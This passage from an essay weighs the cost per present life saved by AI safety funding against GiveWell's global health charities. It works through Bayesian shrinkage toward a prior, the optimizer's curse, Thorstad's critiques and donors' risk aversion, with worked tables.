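The biological figure needs an even more generous assumption, that the best work is about 100 times as effective as Millett and Snyder-Beattie supposed. Their model gives $770 to $30,000 per life-year at a discount rate of 1% a year and $1,300 to $52,000 at 5%. Those figures include some future people, so they aren't strictly estimates for people alive today. These costs are reasonable by the standards of health care in rich countries, which often pay up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life, but they are much higher than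 GiveWell's.

### Three verdicts

Denkenberger and colleagues conclude that AI safety saves the lives of people alive today more cheaply than global health charities do. Their cost ranges for the two overlap, so this isn't certain even on their own numbers. If the cost per life saved through AI safety follows the lognormal distribution described earlier, there is about an 89% chance that it is less than $5,000. Denkenberger and colleagues also conclude that both AI safety and preparations for losing electricity and industry deserve more money.

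Nikola Jurkovic's 2023 models, which measure a career's effect in microdooms, support the same conclusion by a wider margin. His logarithmic model implies a cost of $8 to $216 per life, depending on the size of the field. But if the field has achieved only what Sempere's lowest guess suggests, adding one career to a field of 350 people saves about 400 lives for $3 million. That is $7,500 per life, which is more than GiveWell's average.

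Lifland considers the options roughly equal, because AI safety's 12-fold advantage over GiveWell is within the margin of error of such rough inputs. The choice may then depend on the individual. Lifland points out that someone might be unusually well suited to safety research, or might have little to contribute to it directly and prefer to donate to other causes.

One reader asked whether such a ranking meant putting all the money into the cheapest option until something else became cheaper. It does for a donor who trusts the estimates and only wants to save as many lives as possible. Lifland doesn't trust the estimates enough to strongly favor one cause.

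Lewis thinks that reducing extinction risk is a good way to help people alive today but probably not the best. He thinks we should be suspicious if it were, because people mostly chose this work for the sake of future generations, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were also the cheapest way to save present lives. His published average of $9,200 per life-year is about 124 times the cost per life-year of the Congolese nets. Dividing the money by the average number of life-years saved instead gives about $3,000 per life-year, which is still 40 times the cost of the nets.

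But his verdict depends on a 1% risk of extinction over a century. If the risk is 10% within a decade, as Hubinger believes, and the same $100 billion removes 1% of it, saving a life costs about $12,000. That is still more than twice GiveWell's average, but close to the $11,000 that a program at its current threshold might cost.

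## How far to trust a result built on guesses

Studies of malaria prevention support GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 per life saved, while Lifland's estimate of $375 depends on a guess about what safety research achieves. A donor who concludes from these figures alone that safety research is 13 times as cost-effective is trusting both estimates equally.

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against taking such guesses at face value in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you also make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If you take the guess at face value, you should let the child drown. Karnofsky would first move the guess toward a prior, which is what you would have expected such a donation to achieve before seeing the estimate. The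 weaker the evidence for the guess, the further it should move.

The review site BeerAdvocate does something similar when it ranks beers, in effect giving each beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

### Adjusting an estimate of $50 per life

Estimates of cost-effectiveness differ by factors of ten or more, so the adjustment is easier on a logarithmic scale. Let 0 mean as good as GiveWell's charities, 1 mean ten times as good and 2 mean a hundred times as good. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves on this scale:

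weight on the estimate = prior spread² ÷ (prior spread² + error²)

adjusted value = prior + weight × (estimate − prior)

The spread and the error are standard deviations, measured in powers of ten. For example, an estimate might put AI safety at 100 times as good as GiveWell's charities, or $50 per life, with an error of 1.5, which gives about a one-in-three chance that the estimate is wrong by a factor of more than 32. The prior might be centered on GiveWell's charities with a spread of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of projects would be between a third as good and three times as good as those charities.

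The weight on the estimate is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 2.25) = 0.1. The adjusted value is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and 10^0.2 is about 1.6, so AI safety is still better, but only by a factor of 1.6, at about $3,200 per life. With the same prior and error, Lifland's advantage shrinks from 13 times to 1.3.

More evidence would help if it were independent. If nine independent estimates were each 100 times the benchmark, with an error of 1.5, their average would have an error of 0.5, and the adjusted value would be ten times the benchmark. But published estimates for AI safety often share inputs. More evidence about a single input also has limited value, because even knowing the exact probability of catastrophe would not reduce the uncertainty about what money achieves.

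Karnofsky warns that dividing a rough estimate by ten, or even by 10,000, may not be cautious enough. In his example, which uses an ordinary scale, the prior is centered on zero with a spread of 1, and a claim of *X* with an error of *X* is adjusted to *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so bolder claims deserve less weight in the decision. On the logarithmic scale with a fixed error, a bolder claim always gives a higher adjusted value. The result therefore depends on the shape of the distributions as well as their width.

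### The choice of prior

Changing the prior can reverse the conclusion. For the same estimate of 100 times the benchmark, with the same error, the adjusted values are:

| Prior spread | Prior centered on the benchmark | Prior centered on a tenth of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 0.2 times |
| 1 | 4.1 times | 0.8 times |
| 1.5 | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 19 times | 8.3 times |

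Data on health programs roughly indicate the spread. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), the best of about 100 health interventions in developing countries was around 50 times as cost-effective as the median. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle, which implies a spread of about 0.7. With a prior centered on the benchmark, this spread gives an adjusted value of 2.3 times the benchmark.

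But GiveWell's charities are among the best health programs. If a typical project is only a fiftieth as good, the adjusted value falls to about a tenth of the benchmark. It's unclear whether health programs are the right comparison for AI research, and errors in the health data probably exaggerate the differences between programs.

Asteroid searches are a closer comparison in one respect, since they also address extinction. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, estimates that such searches saved existing people for roughly $10,000 each, which is about half as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. A prior centered near the benchmark therefore isn't absurdly generous. The comparison is limited, though, because astronomers can count asteroids, but there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate a rate.

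David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, showed how much the spread in charities' cost-effectiveness alone can change an estimate. He took an estimate that the best charities treating a parasitic disease save a life for $100, and assumed it described the top 5% of such charities. An untested charity should then cost about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, but only about $260 if they span a factor of ten.

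According to the reply to Karnofsky, his examples work only because their priors nearly rule out high values. In the example above, a prior with a spread of 0.5 gives a project only about one chance in 30,000 of being at least 100 times as good as the benchmark. Someone who sees a serious argument for such a project might reasonably conclude that the prior was too narrow.

The reply also considers an all-or-nothing model, in which an estimate is either right or worth nothing. Under this model, an estimate of 100 times the benchmark needs only a 1% chance of being right to match it. The AI safety researcher Anna Salamon once estimated that AI risk research saves eight existing lives per dollar. That estimate would need only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being right to match the benchmark.

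Even this model needs a prior, as one of the reply's own examples shows. An invention has a 50% chance of being worth 1, a 0.01% chance of being worth 100, and is otherwise worthless, so its expected value is 0.51. An analyst who is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, says it is worth 100. The expected value rises only to 0.54, because nearly all inventions that such an analyst values at 100 are worth less.

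Discounting an estimate twice for the same reason would also be a mistake. Millett and Snyder-Beattie deliberately chose a cautious figure of 1%, so a donor who then applies a skeptical prior to their result may be doing this.

Karnofsky agreed that the adjustment doesn't defeat the case for existential risk charities in general. He thinks it defeats the case for those whose only argument is that the stakes are enormous. He also doubts that people can usually write down a good prior, and prefers to rely partly on intuition. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for him years before running Anthropic, likewise thought the formula was better for showing why rough estimates mislead than for calculating precise corrections.

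### Choosing the best-looking estimate

Errors do more damage when a donor compares many projects and picks the best-looking one. If ten projects are all exactly as good as GiveWell's charities, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, there is a 62% chance that at least one looks at least 100 times as good. Half the time, the best-looking project seems at least 177 times as good.

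Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It resembles bidding for a building contract, where the lowest bidder has often underestimated the cost. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the option with the highest estimate isn't necessarily a bad decision, but it is a mistake to expect that option to be as good as it looked.

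*The best cause will disappoint you*, by titotal, warns that decisions can go wrong when some estimates are much rougher than others. In its simulation, speculative and well-studied projects were equally good, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative ones. A donor who followed the highest estimate chose a speculative project 93% of the time. Ignoring the speculative projects would have saved nearly twice as many lives on average.

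Smith and Winkler propose adjusting every estimate toward a prior before comparing them, with the same weights as in Karnofsky's formula. This removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the error estimates are right. The simulation can fairly be criticized as a history of the field, because nobody picked AI safety by ranking random numbers. People have argued about the danger for years, and some changed their minds as evidence came in. But this objection doesn't help a donor who today picks the lowest of a dozen published costs per life.

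GiveWell also selects the programs that look best. If estimates for ten equally good health programs had errors of a factor of two, the best-looking program would typically seem nearly three times as good as it was. GiveWell applies discounts before publishing its figures, but says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it doesn't know whether its approach to this problem is correct. Since most AI safety estimates include no such discount, comparing them directly with GiveWell's figures favors AI safety.

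### Thorstad's corrections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that calculations that count humanity's whole future mishandle risk over long periods, ignore other dangers and assume too large a population. These objections matter much less if only people alive today count.

The first mistake is easiest to see in Bostrom's calculation that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, if Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years. For humanity to have even that tiny chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must fall below about two in a million per century. But many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% this century, and nobody today can do much about the risk a million years from now.

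Only the next century or so matters for people alive today. An estimate can still go wrong by assuming that protection lasts longer than it does, but if the protection in Lifland's estimate ends when the funding stops, the cost per life saved rises only from $375 to $1,250. Thorstad's corrections for the distant future are far larger.

His second point is that people saved from one danger may die from another. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. If the total risk is 20% per century, humanity lasts about four more centuries on average. In one of their three models, that shorter future raises the cost of saving a life-year from $18–50 to $7,100–20,000. If the program reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to $35,000–100,000.

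People alive today have about 45 years left on average, which limits their exposure to other catastrophes. If those catastrophes carry a 20% risk per century, about a tenth of the people saved from an AI catastrophe now would later die in a different one. The program would then save only 6% or 7% fewer life-years.

In Thorstad's models, a higher total risk usually makes reducing that risk less valuable, because humanity probably won't survive long anyway. A reader replied to Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that the danger could be high for a few centuries and then become very low, which would make survival now worth far more. Someone who counts only present lives doesn't have to settle this, because on their count removing 1% of the risk from AI is still more valuable when that risk is higher.

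The third correction concerns people who haven't been born. Thorstad cites projections that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live if birth rates stay low, far fewer than the trillions in many calculations. This doesn't affect a count of the 8.3 billion people alive today. It would affect the freshman's calculator, which also counts half of 165 billion future people. Using 30 billion instead would cut its total from about 90 billion people to 23 billion.

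A complaint in one of Thorstad's footnotes may matter more for present lives than his three main points. Multiplying separate averages gives the wrong answer if the inputs depend on each other. The risk from AI might be high precisely because the problem is hard to solve, in which case money would remove less of it. As an invented example, consider two equally likely possibilities:

| | Risk of extinction | Share removed by $1 billion | Present lives saved |
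|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is fairly easy | 2% | 1% | 1.66 million |
| The problem is very hard | 50% | 0.01% | 415,000 |

The program saves about 1.04 million lives on average, at $960 each. Multiplying the average risk of 26% by the average reduction of about 0.5% gives 10.9 million lives at $92 each, which is more than ten times too optimistic. The published costs per life come from simple multiplications that don't correct for this error.

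Thorstad argues that if earlier calculations missed three important factors, there are probably others that nobody has noticed. The same reasoning applies here. Some errors are much simpler, such as when the freshman wrongly credited a 0.75% forecast to Samotsvety.

### Long shots and sure things

A donor could accept every input to the estimate and still prefer a more certain way to save lives. Many people would rather save 100 people for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving all 8.3 billion, even though the gamble saves 8,300 people on average.

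Rethink Priorities tested several attitudes of this kind in Duffy's model. Some donors dislike the chance that their money might achieve nothing or do harm. Others are content to change a probability slightly but dislike being unsure by how much, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Still others care most about avoiding the worst outcomes, whoever prevents them.

Three of the 12 scenarios show how much this matters. In the first, a project has a 90% chance of affecting existential risk, and a 90% chance that any effect is good. The second has almost the same average effect, but a 45% chance that any effect is harmful. The third shares that 45% chance and has only a 20% chance of any effect. The table gives their value as a multiple of malaria nets, calculated from Duffy's rounded results:

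| Donor's attitude | Reliable project | Project that may backfire | Long shot that may backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral about risk | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Slightly averse to making no difference, first method | 0.1 | Harmful | Harmful |
| Slightly averse to making no difference, second method | 2 | Harmful | Harmful |
| Slightly averse to ambiguity | 8 | 6 | 0.4 |
| More averse to ambiguity | 8 | 2.5 | Harmful |
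| Moderately averse to the worst outcomes | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Averse to the worst outcomes and to ambiguity | 1 | 0.4 | Harmful |

"Harmful" means that the donor would rather do nothing. The methods in the second and third rows describe nearly the same attitude, yet their results for the reliable project differ by a factor of 20. Knowing that a donor is risk-averse is therefore not enough to determine the answer.

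Duffy concludes that giving extra weight to the worst outcomes favors existential risk work, which makes sense because the work resembles insurance against disaster. Oddly, though, the summary table shows the reliable project's advantage over nets falling from 10 times to 1.3 times under this attitude. These figures also include the next few generations. If only people alive today count, the 10 in the first row drops to about 3.

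Someone who dislikes long shots might reconsider after looking at the combined effect of many donors. If 100,000 donors each lower the risk by one in a million, together they lower it by ten percentage points. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that supporters of this work shouldn't appeal to tiny probabilities at all, because some interventions have a reasonable chance of success.

Suppose a donor values a result by the square root of the number of lives saved, so that saving four times as many people is only twice as good. Saving 100 people for certain is worth 10, while a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8.3 billion is worth 0.09, so the donor refuses the gamble. But if 100,000 such donors choose together, they can either save 10 million people for certain, worth about 3,200, or take a 10% chance of saving everyone, worth about 9,100, so as a group they should take the gamble.

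The argument depends on how much the group can achieve. With these numbers, the gamble is better only if there are more than about 12,000 donors, who together lower the risk by at least 1.2 percentage points. The 2023 models of AI safety careers assume that the field has already achieved far more than that, but most of Sempere's range of 0.01% to 2% is below the 1.2-point threshold. Adding up contributions also doesn't help if each one achieves less than the last.

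### Reporting more than one number

A single figure for cost per life hides most of these problems. GiveWell typically hasn't published ranges for its estimates either, and *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues that it should, partly so it can mark down the less certain ones. Even a donor who doesn't mind risk has reason to want that adjustment, because uncertain estimates are more likely to be too high.

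The range and the chance of beating the benchmark are both easy to calculate for the earlier estimate of 100 times. With the prior centered on GiveWell's charities, the adjusted results are:

| Prior spread | Median | Average | Middle 90% of possibilities | Chance of beating the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2.9 times | 0.3–10 times | 66% |
| 1 | 4.1 times | 26 times | 0.2–96 times | 77% |
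| 2 | 19 times | 870 times | 0.2–1,800 times | 86% |

The average, which determines expected lives saved, varies 300-fold depending on the prior. Karnofsky has said that using averages on a logarithmic scale hardly changed his results, which is true for narrow priors but not for wide ones. In the last row, about nine-tenths of the average comes from cases where saving a life costs less than $5.

The chance of beating the benchmark is much more stable than the average, but a donor needs both figures. A project with a 10% chance of being 100 times as good as the benchmark, and a 90% chance of being worthless, is ten times as good on average but will probably turn out worse.

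For example, Denkenberger and colleagues' range, without a prior, has a median of $440 per life and an 89% chance of costing less than GiveWell's $5,000. Adding a prior centered on GiveWell's figure with a spread of 0.5 raises the median to about $2,700, with a range of roughly $530 to $14,000, and lowers the chance of beating GiveWell to 73%. That 73% is the chance that AI safety is the better use of the money on average, and any particular donation still has only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe.
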